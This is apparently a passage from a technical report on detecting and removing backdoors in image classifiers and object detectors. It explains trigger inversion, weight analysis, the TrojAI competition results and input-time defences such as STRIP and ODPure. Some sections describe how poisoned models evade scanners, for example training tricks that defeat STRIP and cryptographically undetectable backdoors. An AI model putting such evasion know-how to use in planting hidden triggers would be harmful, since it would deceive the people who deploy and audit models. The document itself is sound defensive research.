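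Researchers also accept quite low detection rates as success. *SCR* (2026) compares nine methods on twelve attacks, giving most methods 30 trusted images per class, and counts a method as having failed if its TPR is below 80%. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) found that two older methods, Deep k-NN and HOLMES, were almost never wrong about the images they flagged but typically caught only 75–80% of the poisoned ones. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, catching 80% leaves 500 poisoned images, many more than the 75 that were enough for Tsipras and colleagues. The ASR after retraining on the remaining images is a better measure than the TPR because it measures whether the backdoor survives.

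### Checking files and their sources

Some attacks are easier to stop by checking where the data came from. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one pixel. If a dataset's publisher lists a hash for each image, users can recompute the hashes after downloading and discard any file that doesn't match. This would stop the expired-domain attack described earlier.

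Hashes can't distinguish malicious changes from harmless ones, such as a website resizing its pictures. By August 2022, so many images in LAION-400M had changed that discarding every mismatch could have removed nearly half the dataset. Hashes also can't detect images that were poisoned before the publisher computed the hashes. Recording who supplied and labelled each image helps with those. If one worker's images turn out to be poisoned, the developer can remove everything from that worker, including poisoned images that the other methods missed, and retrain the model.

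### Detector annotations

The experiments in this section all used classifiers. To test Activation Clustering on traffic signs, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues took video frames with a labelled box around each sign, cut out the signs and trained a classifier on them. They therefore didn't test whether the method can find a bad box in a whole scene.

Developers should be able to adapt the feature-based methods to attacks that change labels. A developer could collect the features inside every box labelled "teddy bear" and look for a group that resembles people. Attacks that hide objects are harder to detect, because the attacker deletes the person's box and leaves no labelled example to group or score. The developer would have to look for people who are missing boxes, perhaps with a second detector trained on other data.

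## Inspecting a finished model for a backdoor

A company that downloads a finished model rarely gets the training images, so it usually can't search them for bull's-eyes. But it can run the model, read its weights and collect some clean images. A backdoor scanner uses some or all of these to judge whether the model has a backdoor.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Trigger inversion means searching for an input pattern that would act as a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) describes the best-known method. Making a clean model label pictures of people, cars and dogs all as "teddy bear" should take a large change to the pictures. In a backdoored model, the attacker's trigger already does this, so the smallest change that works can't be larger than the trigger.

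The scanner treats each class in turn as a possible target class. It searches for a pattern *Δ* and a mask *m*, and applies them to an image *x* by

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

This is the blending formula from earlier, except that the mask gives every pixel its own opacity. The search then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(f(x'),\, y_t\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

where *X* is a set of clean images, *f* is the model and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the class under test. The first term is the cross-entropy loss with "teddy bear", say, as the label for every image. The second is the size of the mask. A mask that fully covers 16 pixels has a size of 16, and so does one that covers 32 pixels at half opacity. The program adjusts *λ* as it goes, so that the mask shrinks as far as possible while more than 99% of the images still go to the class under test.

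Like the search for an adversarial patch, this search keeps the model's weights fixed. Unlike that search, it must also determine how small a working pattern can be.

The scanner now has one mask size per class and has to decide whether any of them is abnormally small. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of class *k*, whose mask has the size *s<sub>k</sub>*, is

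$$a_k = \frac{|s_k - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The scanner flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose a model has seven classes:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median (95) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | 20 | 75 | 5.1 |
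| Bird | 85 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Car | 90 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Chair | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 100 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Person | 105 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Bus | 110 | 15 | 1.0 |

The median distance is 10, so the scanner divides each distance by 14.8 and flags only "teddy bear". The method uses medians because one tiny mask barely changes them but would shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this on six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, and on clean versions of the same models. Every backdoored model had a class with an index above 3, and no clean model had a class above 2. In four of the six backdoored models, the scanner flagged only the target class. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 classes that were not targets. A normal distribution would put about 29 of 1,283 classes that far below the median by chance, although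 the clean version of the model had none.

### What the search finds and what it misses

A recovered trigger need not look like the attacker's to work. For the digit model, the recovered trigger was in the same corner as the original square but had a mask size of 12 instead of 16. For one of the face models, it was in a different part of the picture and less than a tenth of the original's size. All the recovered triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 97.5% and activated the same neurons as the originals.

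Searching every class also takes time. The 1,283-class model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, at 14.6 seconds per class. The team says larger models could take up to 17 days. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

The bull's-eye would be harder to find this way because it turns only people into teddy bears. A mask that also has to turn cars and dogs into teddy bears might be as large as the mask for any other class. The scanner could search each pair of classes separately, but 80 classes make 6,320 ordered pairs, which would take about 26 hours at 14.6 seconds each.

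*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can miss even simple patch backdoors, the kind it was designed to find, when it gets stuck on a poor solution. It can also find a near-perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one such trigger looked like an aeroplane and made the model output "airplane". The paper proposes judging a recovered trigger by how its effect changes when the defender repairs the model, instead of by its size.

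The mask also limits which triggers the search can represent. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing methods assume a fixed pattern in the image and fail when the trigger is a style change applied to the whole image. No single mask and pattern can reproduce a change that depends on what is already in the image.

### The TrojAI tests

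Six backdoored models are a small sample, and the researchers knew which ones were backdoored. The TrojAI programme tested scanners on far more models, and competitors didn't know which were clean. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. According to Reese and colleagues, it focused on finished models because many organizations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can't see how they were trained. A second phase, which began in 2022, covered more kinds of AI and added backdoor removal.

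For each round, the test team trained clean and backdoored models and split them into three sets. The public set was for developing scanners. A sealed test set stayed on servers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where teams could submit a scanner about every 12 hours. Frequent submissions let a team tune its scanner to the sealed models by keeping changes that raise its score, so the test team kept a third set, also sealed, to check for this.

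Later rounds released fewer public models, some only one clean and one backdoored. This is closer to the situation of a real buyer, who won't have a hundred labelled examples of the attack they are worried about.

At first, the programme ranked scanners by the cross-entropy between their stated probability of a backdoor and the truth. A scanner that gave a clean model a probability of 0.9 had a loss of 2.3 on it, and one that gave 0.999 had a loss of 6.9, though both were wrong. Teams worked hard to make their probabilities less extreme, which did not help them find backdoors.

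The programme later switched to ROC-AUC. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold for flagging a model varies. The AUC, used earlier to judge SCEME, is the area under that curve. Here it is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

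A buyer still has to choose a threshold, and a high ROC-AUC doesn't reveal where it should be.

### Why detectors are harder to scan

A trigger for a classifier changes one label, but in a detector it can relabel an object, hide it, create one or move its box, and which of these to search for isn't known before the scan. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts the possible combinations of target class, trigger location and resulting box location. An image 300 pixels square has about two billion possible boxes, so with 80 classes there are more than 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, without counting the different ways the trigger could look.

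Trigger inversion uses gradients, which describe how a slight change in the trigger would change the detector's output, to search for a trigger. The detector's last steps, discarding low-confidence boxes and deleting duplicates, are all-or-nothing decisions, so they provide no useful gradient. Cheng and colleagues therefore run the search on the raw boxes, before the detector filters them.

They narrow the search in several ways:

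- **Position.** A trigger far from an object rarely affects it reliably, so the scanner only tries places on or near existing objects.
- **Boxes.** SSD, a common one-stage detector, always produces 8,732 raw boxes and labels most of them "background". One of them nearly always lies close to any given area. When a trigger seems to move a box, the original box has really become background and another raw box has taken on a visible label. The scanner can therefore treat a moved box as two changes of label.
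- **Classes.** Before the main search, the scanner puts random patches on objects and records how much each other class's score rises. It keeps the five most promising pairs of original and target class. The random patches aren't working triggers, but poisoning tends to leave the two classes close together, so even a crude patch can reveal the pair.
- **Shape.** The search keeps the trigger within a polygon whose outline it can adjust. Without this, the search tends to produce scattered pixels, which may not set off a backdoor that responds only to a precise shape.

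For each pair of classes, the scanner first adjusts the trigger to push all the boxes around the object towards the target class. Most of them will never change, but a few become slightly more confident. It then concentrates on those by minimizing

$$\sum_i w_i \, c_i \, \ell_i$$

where *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the cross-entropy loss of box *i* with the target class as its label, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the confidence that the box currently gives that class. For an attack on a visible object, *w<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the box overlaps the object enough and −1 if it doesn't. A nearby box with a "teddy bear" confidence of 0.2 counts 200 times as much as one with 0.001, so the hopeless boxes stop dominating the search.

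Last, the scanner flags the model as backdoored only if the recovered trigger has an ASR of at least 60% and an average confidence of at least 0.8. The scanner checks confidence because natural adversarial patches often fool clean detectors more than half the time, though usually with lower confidence.

The paper's abstract reports a ROC-AUC consistently above 0.9 across 334 clean and 360 backdoored models, covering four detector designs and six attacks. Its list of contributions instead gives 304 clean and 290 backdoored models. On the public models from TrojAI's two object-detection rounds, the scanner caught 95.4% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the clean ones. A version of Neural Cleanse adapted for detectors caught 34.9% and wrongly flagged 19.9%.

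The sealed results are stronger evidence because the team couldn't inspect the models. In round 13, the team's scanner had a ROC-AUC of 0.926, against 0.763 for the runner-up. Reese and colleagues list a best score of 0.93 for that round, which agrees with the team's own figure. In round 10, which had fewer detector designs and kinds of attack, the team's scanner came second with 0.951, behind one with 0.963. The team's scanner took about seven minutes per model in round 13, whereas several older scanners needed an average of 50 hours in round 10.

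### Reading a detector's raw predictions

A scanner might not need to find the trigger if poisoning changes an object detector's predictions on clean images. DistScan, presented in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), checks for such a change in the raw predictions, before non-maximum suppression removes duplicate boxes. It runs the detector on clean images and counts the raw predictions for each class. In a clean detector, each class's share of the predictions should roughly match its share of the labelled objects in the training set. Training on poisoned images tends to shift these shares even when no trigger is present.

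DistScan measures the shift by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted shares *P* and the training shares *Q*:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \log\frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M_c = \frac{P_c+Q_c}{2}$$

Suppose 50% of the labelled objects in a training set are people, 30% are cars and 20% are teddy bears. A detector whose raw predictions are 49% people, 31% cars and 20% teddy bears has a divergence below 0.0001. A detector whose raw predictions are 40% people, 25% cars and 35% teddy bears has a divergence of 0.014, over 100 times as high. If the threshold lies between the two, DistScan flags the second detector.

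The team trained 288 object detectors for the main test, a quarter of them clean. They used two designs, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and three attacks in which a single trigger affects the whole scene. One attack was *BadDet*'s global misclassification, another hid every object, and the third filled the image with false ones. On average, DistScan correctly classified 96.99% of the models as clean or backdoored.

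That figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers set each threshold to give the highest accuracy on the same models they were testing. They also kept only backdoored detectors whose mean average precision fell below 5% when the trigger was present. An attacker who wants to relabel one person would plant a much narrower backdoor. On 360 further models, which covered *BadDet*'s other three attacks and two more detector designs, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.87. One of those attacks, regional misclassification, is the closest to the bull's-eye, so 0.87 is the better guide to how well DistScan would detect the bull's-eye backdoor.

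DistScan is also sensitive to its settings. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, it was 95.4% accurate when it ignored raw predictions with a confidence below 0.0005. Raising that threshold to 0.001 lowered the accuracy to 67.6%, where guessing would give 50%. With Faster R-CNN on VOC, it was 96.3% accurate when the clean images were cropped to single objects, but 67.6% with whole photographs.

The buyer also needs to know how common each class was in the training set. Wang, Zhao and colleagues note that many publishers document this without releasing the images. But an attacker who publishes the model also writes its documentation, and could adjust the reported frequencies to fit the model's predictions.

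In the same experiments, ODSCAN flagged none of the backdoored models in the main test, including those with global misclassification. Cheng and colleagues had reported that it caught 29 of 30 object detectors with that attack and raised no false alarms. Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that ODSCAN depends on a local trigger and a particular pair of classes, and that it can't recover patterned triggers such as a chessboard when their size and shape are unknown. This may explain the failures in their experiments, but not the earlier success. The two teams used different datasets and trained their own backdoored models, and neither result comes from a sealed test. ODSCAN's score of 0.926 in round 13 is good evidence of how well it detects the kinds of backdoor in that round, but much weaker evidence of how well it detects others.

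### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis examines the suspect model's weights without running the model on any images. The defender collects many models known to be clean or backdoored, computes a set of numbers from each model's weights, and trains an ordinary classifier on those numbers to tell the two groups apart. The numbers can be simple, such as the average, spread and largest value of the weights in each layer, or they can be singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions.

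One method that Reese and colleagues describe uses the weights themselves. It puts all of a model's weights into one long list *T* and computes the probability of a backdoor as

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(W\cdot T+b)}}$$

where training on the known models sets *W* and *b*. Since a list of millions of weights would make it easy to fit accidental differences, the method first keeps the 25 most informative blocks of weights, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

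This works best when the models have a common starting point. If every model began as the same downloaded network, the defender can subtract the original weights and study only what training changed. Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. The 500th weight might belong to a neuron that responds to wheels in one model and to ears in another. Sorting the weights by size within each block removes the dependence on order. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers trained from scratch, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNet models that began from the same downloaded weights, because it discarded useful information about position.

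The table compares the ROC-AUCs of this linear method with those of a method based on weight statistics and with the best other result that Reese and colleagues list for the same round. The linear method's figures are the best of seven versions, so they slightly overstate its performance.

| Round and task | Linear method | Weight statistics | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
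| 11, image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis matched or beat every other method in some rounds but fell well behind in round 13, where the linear method did little better than guessing. Round 10 also involved object detection, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the greater variety in round 13. Round 10 used one dataset, two detector designs and two kinds of attack, while round 13 used more of each. With 185 public models spread over so many combinations, the classifier had few examples of each.

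In an experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger, weight analysis became less accurate as the models grew. This could be because a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, while a small one needs bigger changes to fewer weights. It could also be because larger models give the classifier that analyzes them more numbers to learn from, so it needs more reference models. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

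The main practical obstacle is training the reference models. A buyer checking one unfamiliar detector would have to train dozens or hundreds of similar ones and plant backdoors in half of them. This is more realistic for an organization that checks many models of the same design, because it can train the reference set once and then scan each new model quickly.

### What the programme concluded

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew, but note that it needs far more computing. They consider weight analysis best for smaller models when reference sets are available. The results for detectors fit this judgement. But the programme doesn't compare the two methods cleanly, because teams entered whichever scanner they had tuned best, and some combined several kinds of evidence. One team, for example, used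 candidate triggers to record which classes a detector confused with which, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.76 in round 13, and its loss matches the runner-up's, so it was probably the same entry.

Scanners that worked for one kind of model often failed on another. Teams could adapt the general idea from images to text, but this took significant work, partly because a search can change a pixel's colour gradually but must swap one whole word for another. Even among image models, a scanner's score in one round poorly predicted its score in the next.

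The report therefore advises organizations to combine several protections: checks on where data and models came from, tests by a dedicated team before use, filters on incoming data, and monitoring for odd behaviour. This makes sense for image models because the methods fail in different ways. Neural Cleanse can miss a trigger that is a change of style with no fixed pattern, while weight analysis doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. But a buyer who rejects a model if any one of several scanners flags it will also reject every clean model that any of them flags by mistake.

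### Backdoors that a scan can miss

Natural backdoors, described earlier, cause many of those false alarms, because trigger inversion can find a working trigger in a model that nobody tampered with. A scan done before fine-tuning can also miss a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents one in pretrained image networks that becomes active only after fine-tuning, so a buyer should scan a model again after fine-tuning it.

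In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, there are backdoors for which no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored model from a clean one much better than guessing.

The most general result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to any classifier, but only when the defender can do nothing except submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. The attacker then triggers the backdoor by slightly changing an image so that it contains a valid signature. A defender without the key has practically no chance of finding such an image by trial and error, though someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check.

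In a stronger result, the backdoor stays hidden even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. This result covers only certain simple models, whose training draws random features and then learns how to weight them. The attacker draws those features from a secretly altered distribution that looks random to anyone without the key. Nobody has proved the same for the deep networks in ordinary classifiers and detectors.

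In both cases the attacker controls the training or changes the finished model. The theorem therefore applies to a dishonest contractor or a tampered download, but not to someone who can only add poisoned images to another person's dataset. Such an attacker can't insert a signature check or choose the random numbers that training uses. The backdoor has to be something gradient descent will learn from examples, such as a response to a bull's-eye on a shirt. The proof gives no reason to think a scanner can't find this kind of backdoor, though a scanner could still miss it.

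The theorem also leaves open whether a defender can disable a backdoor without finding it first. Reese and colleagues say this could avoid some of the difficulty of perfect detection, and they cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that it might be practical.

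## Catching a trigger in use and removing a backdoor

If a company has to use a model that no scan can fully clear, it can still check each incoming image for a trigger, clean the images, or alter the model in the hope that any backdoor stops working. One advantage of checking images over scanning the model is that the trigger is in the image during an attack, so the company doesn't have to search for it among all possible patterns.

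### Blending the image with others

A trigger that works on any image should still work when the image is heavily distorted. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect triggers by blending each incoming image with several clean images, one at a time, and running the classifier on each blend. If the classifier's confidence stays very high across the blends, the incoming image probably contains a trigger.

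In the main example, a small square in the corner of an image makes a classifier read every handwritten digit as 7. When a clean 8 was blended in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the classifier's answers varied, but when the 8 had the square on it, the answer was always 7.

STRIP measures uncertainty by the average entropy of the blends:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

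Here *N* is the number of blends, *M* is the number of classes, and *y<sub>n,i</sub>* is the probability that the model assigns to class *i* for blend *n*. With three classes, a blend with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.49 bits, while one with 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 has an entropy of 0.09 bits. If all of a clean photograph's blends resemble the first and all of a triggered photograph's blends resemble the second, a threshold of 0.5 bits separates the two photographs.

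The formula scores each answer separately, so a model that confidently read four blends as 5, 3, 0 and 7 would have a low entropy even though all four answers differed. This may be why STRIP did worst on digits. Clean digits had an average entropy of about 0.2 bits, compared with about 1 bit for the photographs in CIFAR-10.

The defender has no triggered images, so they have to set the threshold using clean ones. For one CIFAR-10 model, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If entropies follow a normal distribution, 1% of clean images fall below 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27. With the threshold set there, the check flags about 1% of clean images, which is its false rejection rate (FRR).

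At that setting, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images in each test on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. For the square on digits, it let through 1.85% of triggered images, which contradicts the paper's claim that this share, the false acceptance rate (FAR), always stayed below 1%. STRIP also caught a Hello Kitty cartoon blended over the whole image, a kind of trigger that Neural Cleanse can miss because it searches for small ones. But the margin was thin, with the highest entropy of any triggered image at 0.0024 and the lowest of any clean image at 0.0035.

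The check is fairly fast. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds.

### Triggers that survive blending badly

The bull's-eye is a hard case for STRIP because it triggers the backdoor only in photographs of people, and blending such a photograph with pictures of cars and dogs makes the person harder to recognize.

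Gao and colleagues tested a trigger of this kind. The model classified triggered images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" 98.20% of the time, but did so for only 19.7% of triggered ships and 12.4% of triggered trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed somewhat, but a defender would need some triggered images to use the difference. The team therefore concludes that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers.

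An attacker who expects STRIP can also prepare for it, most simply by adding blended images with random labels to the training set. This makes the model uncertain about blends whether or not they contain the trigger. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that this leaves the entropies abnormally high, which a defender might notice. The paper's own attack adds terms to the loss that make the entropies of clean and triggered images nearly identical. This lowered clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36% and the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.97% to 95.16%. Changing the loss requires control of the training, so someone who only contributes images is limited to the random-label method.

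### Checking a detector box by box

Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP to object detectors by averaging the entropy over all the predicted boxes. A trigger may affect only one of those boxes, and the average then mostly hides that box's unusual entropy. With the threshold set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, this version missed at least 30% of triggered images for each of the four attacks in *BadDet*.

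Their alternative, Detector Cleanse, tests each box separately. It blends a region inside the box with 100 patches from clean objects and averages the entropy of the resulting predictions. It flags the image if any box's average falls outside the range

$$[\,m-\Delta,\; m+\Delta\,]$$

where *m* is close to the mean for clean boxes and *Δ* is about two standard deviations. The range has two ends because triggers can have opposite effects. A trigger that creates or relabels an object keeps the model unusually certain. One that hides a person cancels out the evidence for "person" and leaves the model unusually uncertain. In that case the check presumably has to use faint boxes that a detector would normally discard.

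The team tested it on Faster R-CNN with 500 clean and 500 triggered images from VOC. With *Δ* at 0.3, accuracy was 91.0% for object generation, 88.6% for regional misclassification, 87.3% for disappearance and 82.6% for global misclassification. For regional misclassification, which is the closest of the four attacks to the bull's-eye, the FAR was 6.2% and the FRR was 5.2%.

The accuracy, FAR and FRR for regional misclassification can't all be right as the paper defines them. If one error rate is a share of the triggered images and the other a share of the clean images, accuracy should be 94.3%. But the three figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if both error rates were shares of all 1,000 images. In that case, Detector Cleanse missed 12.4% of the triggered images. It did much better than the adapted STRIP under either reading.

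The method also locates the suspicious box, which would help an investigator. It is slower than STRIP because an image with ten boxes requires 1,000 blends. Chan and colleagues didn't test it on a trigger that works on only one class.

### Changing the background

When a backdoored model labels someone in a bus queue "teddy bear", the surrounding queue has little effect on the label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, use this insensitivity to context as a warning sign. Their method, TRACE, faintly blends a series of new backgrounds into the image and tracks the model's confidence in each detected object. A second test changes what they call focal information.

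For the background test, Zhang and colleagues measure the largest deviation in an object's score as the background changes. Suppose the "teddy bear" score stays between 0.96 and 0.98 for a person wearing a bull's-eye, a deviation of 0.02, but ranges from 0.62 to 0.91 for a real teddy bear, a deviation of 0.29. They observed much smaller deviations for objects with a trigger than for clean ones.

This should suit the bull's-eye better than STRIP does. The person and the pattern are both inside the box, and faint changes to the surroundings leave both mostly intact.

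But a steady score is only weak evidence of a trigger, because some clean objects have steady scores too. Zhang and colleagues describe "natural backdoor objects", whose uniform and striking appearance has much the same effect on a model as a trigger. Clean detectors also react to odd surroundings mostly by missing objects rather than losing confidence in them, as *ContextShift* found. A model trained on random backgrounds would depend even less on the background, so the difference TRACE relies on would shrink.

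The inference can also fail in the other direction. In global misclassification, the trigger sits in a corner of the picture, so it is part of the background for every object it relabels. If the new backgrounds weaken the trigger, the false labels will have unsteady scores, like those of clean objects. The umbrella trigger in *CIS-BA* could cause the same problem, because part of it lies outside the person's box. If the trigger has hidden a person, there may be no box to follow.

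TRACE therefore assumes that the evidence for the wrong label is inside the object's box and that the evidence for correct labels is partly outside it. Both assumptions are often true, but neither holds for every attack or object. Dunnett and colleagues left TRACE out of their tests of BadDet+, so those tests don't show how well it works against that stronger attack.

### Cleaning the image instead of rejecting it

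A car can't discard every suspicious picture, because it still has to detect what is on the road. Simple ways of disrupting the trigger tend to harm the rest of the picture. Dunnett and colleagues tried JPEG compression against BadDet+ and found no setting that substantially lowered the ASR without substantially lowering the mean average precision (mAP).

Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, damage the image in many ways and then repair it:

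1. Apply 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise, artificial snow and JPEG compression, at three strengths each. This gives 45 versions of the image.
2. Restore each version with a ready-made diffusion model, a network that reconstructs clean pictures from degraded ones.
3. Run the detector on all 45 restored images.
4. Group boxes that have the same label and nearly the same position. Drop any group with fewer than about ten boxes, and keep the most confident box from each of the others.

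The method depends on the trigger failing in most versions while real objects reappear in many of them. If a man in a bull's-eye got a "person" box in 40 versions and a "teddy bear" box in 5, only "person" would remain. The program groups each label separately instead of taking a majority vote, so with 33 "person" boxes and 12 "teddy bear" boxes, it would output both.

The table gives the ASR of three triggers on COCO before and after cleaning. The second is a picture of a Poké Ball, a red and white ball from a video game.

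| Attack | Detector | Chessboard | Poké Ball | Plain white patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | YOLOv5 | 94.6% → 1.5% | 95.4% → 31.1% | 95.0% → 62.3% |
| Relabelling | Faster R-CNN | 91.9% → 16.3% | 90.9% → 34.9% | 91.1% → 70.9% |
| Disappearance | YOLOv5 | 99.9% → 25.4% | 99.5% → 26.2% | 96.1% → 56.4% |
| Disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 81.7% → 28.0% | 76.1% → 21.3% | 86.6% → 38.5% |
| Generation | YOLOv5 | 99.8% → 0.0% | 99.8% → 29.2% | 88.2% → 57.0% |
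| Generation | Faster R-CNN | 95.4% → 0.0% | 97.6% → 12.0% | 92.6% → 51.2% |

Cleaning worked very well against the chessboard trigger, and the detectors kept nearly all their ordinary performance. For YOLOv5 under the relabelling attack, the trigger lowered mAP from 52.8% to 0.4%, and cleaning restored it to 52.0%.

The white patch is a serious weakness for ODPure because it has no fine detail for the damage to destroy, so the restoration can treat it as a real part of the scene. Zeng and colleagues say that ODPure reduces the ASR of this trigger by over 60%, but their results show a relative reduction of at most 56%. A printed bull's-eye has broad areas of plain colour, so the last two columns are probably a better guide to it than the first. Zeng and colleagues pasted all three triggers into image files and didn't test a real object.

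ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, so a camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce 150 seconds of work every second. The restoration takes most of that time, but it is essential. Without it, the ASR of the disappearance attack on YOLOv5 and COCO was 94.5%, compared with 25.4% for the full method. With the restoration but only one kind of blur instead of all 45 versions, the ASR was 30.0%. The gap between one blur and the full method was bigger on VOC, at 37.4% against 20.8%.

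ODPure cleans the inputs but leaves the model unchanged, so any triggered image that reaches the detector uncleaned will still activate the backdoor.

### Retraining and pruning

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to fine-tune the model on clean data. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, this greatly weakened the relabelling backdoor but left the generation backdoor almost intact.

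One reason fine-tuning on clean images can fail to remove a backdoor is that those images may not affect the weights the backdoor depends on. In the linear classifier from earlier, the attacker put a weight of −20 on a corner pixel that is always black in ordinary pictures. The gradient for that weight is proportional to the pixel's value, which is 0 in every clean image. Fine-tuning would therefore leave the weight at −20, unless the training program also shrinks all weights a little at each step, as many do. In a deep network, the trigger and ordinary objects usually share some weights, so fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor by changing those weights.

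Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM), which Zhu, Wei and colleagues proposed for classifiers in 2023, tries to move the weights further. It looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Here *L* is the loss on the clean images, *θ* is the list of weights, *ε* is the change to the weights and *ρ* limits its size. At each step, the program makes a small change to the weights that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradients are very small if the model already labels the clean images correctly, but they are larger at the changed weights. This still wouldn't help with the corner pixel's weight, whose gradient is 0 whatever the other weights are.

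Dunnett and colleagues tested both methods on backdoored traffic-sign detectors, using ten random selections each of 50 and 100 clean images. Before the repair, the version of BadDet+ that hides signs had an average ASR of 93–98% with the trigger in a fixed position. Afterwards, its ASR stayed above 40% in most cases, even with 100 images. Among the relabelling attacks, the original from *BadDet* generally withstood the repair better than BadDet+. The researchers still consider both relabelling attacks a significant threat in every case except the original attack on FCOS after FT-SAM.

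These reductions are substantial, but a detector that misses a sign 40% of the time is still dangerous. The experiment also used only very small clean sets. A company with 10,000 clean images might do better, though fine-tuning on VOC used thousands of images and still failed to remove the generation backdoor.

Pruning addresses the part of the problem that fine-tuning misses. Fine-Pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2018, first removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, then fine-tunes the remaining network. Neurons that respond only to a trigger, such as the black corner pixel or the yellow square and other triggers in *BadNets*, would be among the first removed.

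Pruning fails when the backdoor uses neurons that the model also needs to recognize ordinary objects. It can also remove useful neurons that happen to be inactive on the defender's clean photographs, such as ones that recognize snow if every photograph was taken in summer. There is little evidence on pruning object detectors. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruning moderately lowered the mAP of some detectors, and Dunnett and colleagues left pruning out because existing versions are designed for convolutional classifiers.

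### What the TrojAI teams achieved

The TrojAI programme scored repairs by a single number, called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

*ACC* is clean accuracy. If a repair cuts the ASR from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 92% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.947 × 0.978, or 0.93. For a model without a backdoor, the first factor is 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the repair's fidelity. The score for clean models matters because a company that can't tell which of its models have backdoors will have to repair them all.

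Reese and colleagues compare three approaches on image classifiers. One is simple weight pruning. The other two, from a team at the research institute SRI, use an extra network that compares the model's activations on an incoming image with its activations on 300 reference images. The extra network either rejects the image or corrects the activations so that the model gives the right label.

| Method | ASR afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
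|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The report's text gives the last score as 0.94. The other columns support that figure if half the models were clean and all of them were nearly perfect before treatment.

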